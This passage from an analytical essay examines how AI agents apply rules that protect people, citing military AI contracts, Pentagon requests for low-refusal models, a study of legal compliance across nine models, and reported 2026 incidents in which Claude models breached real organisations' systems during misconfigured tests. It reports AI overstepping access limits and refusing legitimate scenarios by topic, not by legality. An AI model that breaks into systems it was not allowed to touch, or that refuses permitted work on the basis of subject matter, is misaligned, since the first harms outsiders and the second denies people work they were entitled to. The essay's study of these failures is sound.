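OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War in February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract it quotes is narrower, barring the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that the Pentagon directive cited in the contract does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels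 of human judgment", a phrase that leaves much open to interpretation.

OpenAI also relies on running its models only in data centres, where it can monitor their use, rather than on weapons. This makes it harder to use the models in a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could in principle receive instructions from a data centre. The company says its monitoring and staff would prevent this. It does not say in its announcement whether the models could tell a civilian from a fighter.

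The positions of Google and xAI are less clear. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), an unnamed official claimed that both companies and OpenAI had agreed that their safeguards for ordinary users would not apply to Pentagon work. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off".

A customer can ask a developer to change how readily a model acts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the US military sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", based on records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. An army has innocent reasons to want this, because a planning tool that refuses to discuss violence is of little use to it. But if developers reduce refusals without improving the model's legal judgement, the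 model may also stop refusing some unlawful requests.

### What follows for rules that protect people?

Agents outside the military also work under rules that protect people. A bank might tell an agent to freeze fraudsters' accounts but not honest customers'. A security company might tell one to test only computers whose owners have agreed. Arkin and his critics wrote about weapons, so applying their arguments to these agents is an inference, though some recent results support it.

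A rule against harming protected people works only if the agent can tell who they are. Arkin's ethical governor could obey every rule and still let a robot shoot a misclassified farmer. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language models. The models that mentioned more of the legal constraints also complied with more of them, and the paper attributes violations mainly to a failure to recognise constraints rather than to deliberate rule-breaking. The evidence is only a correlation across nine models, and larger models may simply be better at both mentioning constraints and complying with them. But it suggests that telling an agent more firmly to obey the law would achieve little if the agent had not recognised that the law applied.

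An AI agent with good motives can still misidentify people, so giving models the right aims, as much work on AI safety tries to do, doesn't by itself prevent these mistakes. A bank's agent that aims to protect honest customers will still freeze a pensioner's account if it mistakes her unusual transfer for fraud. If the bank runs many copies of the agent, they may do the same to thousands of people. Good motives can help indirectly by giving the agent a reason to check before acting, but it also needs a way to check, such as permission to phone the pensioner, and enough doubt about its own judgement to realise that it should.

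What an agent does in doubtful cases can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose a security agent finds 1,000 computers, of which 20 belong to the client who hired it and 980 belong to outsiders. It correctly identifies 18 of the client's computers and 930 of the outsiders', and cannot decide about the remaining 52. If it proceeds unless a computer is clearly off limits, it will break into 50 of the outsiders' computers. An equally accurate agent that proceeds only when a computer clearly belongs to the client will break into none of them, but will miss two of the client's.

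The second rule resembles the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I. The argument for it is usually stronger outside war, because a soldier who waits to be certain at a checkpoint may die, while a security agent can stop and ask its client about the 52 computers. But if it asked about thousands, the client might start approving them without looking, much as officers reportedly did with Lavender's targets.

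An agent that acts less readily is also not necessarily better at telling lawful actions from unlawful ones. Li and colleagues found that how often a model refused scenarios only weakly predicted how well it obeyed the law in those it answered. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied less often in those it answered. The three leading commercial models all refused the scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. Those refusals depended on the subject of the scenario rather than its legality. Anyone judging an agent should therefore count the legitimate tasks it declines as well as the harm it avoids.

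These distinctions became practically important in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to a notice beneath Amodei's statement. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the incidents happened during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

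The right remedy depends on how the models identified those systems. If a model misidentified a company's computers as part of the exercise, clearer boundaries or a check before acting might have prevented the break-in. If it correctly identified them as belonging to outsiders and carried on, clearer boundaries would not have stopped it. If it never assessed whose computers they were, its designers could require it to establish that first. Any of these failures could lead to the same break-in, so to tell them apart, investigators would need to know what the testers told the model, what it could see and how it reasoned. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning might not reveal everything that influenced it.
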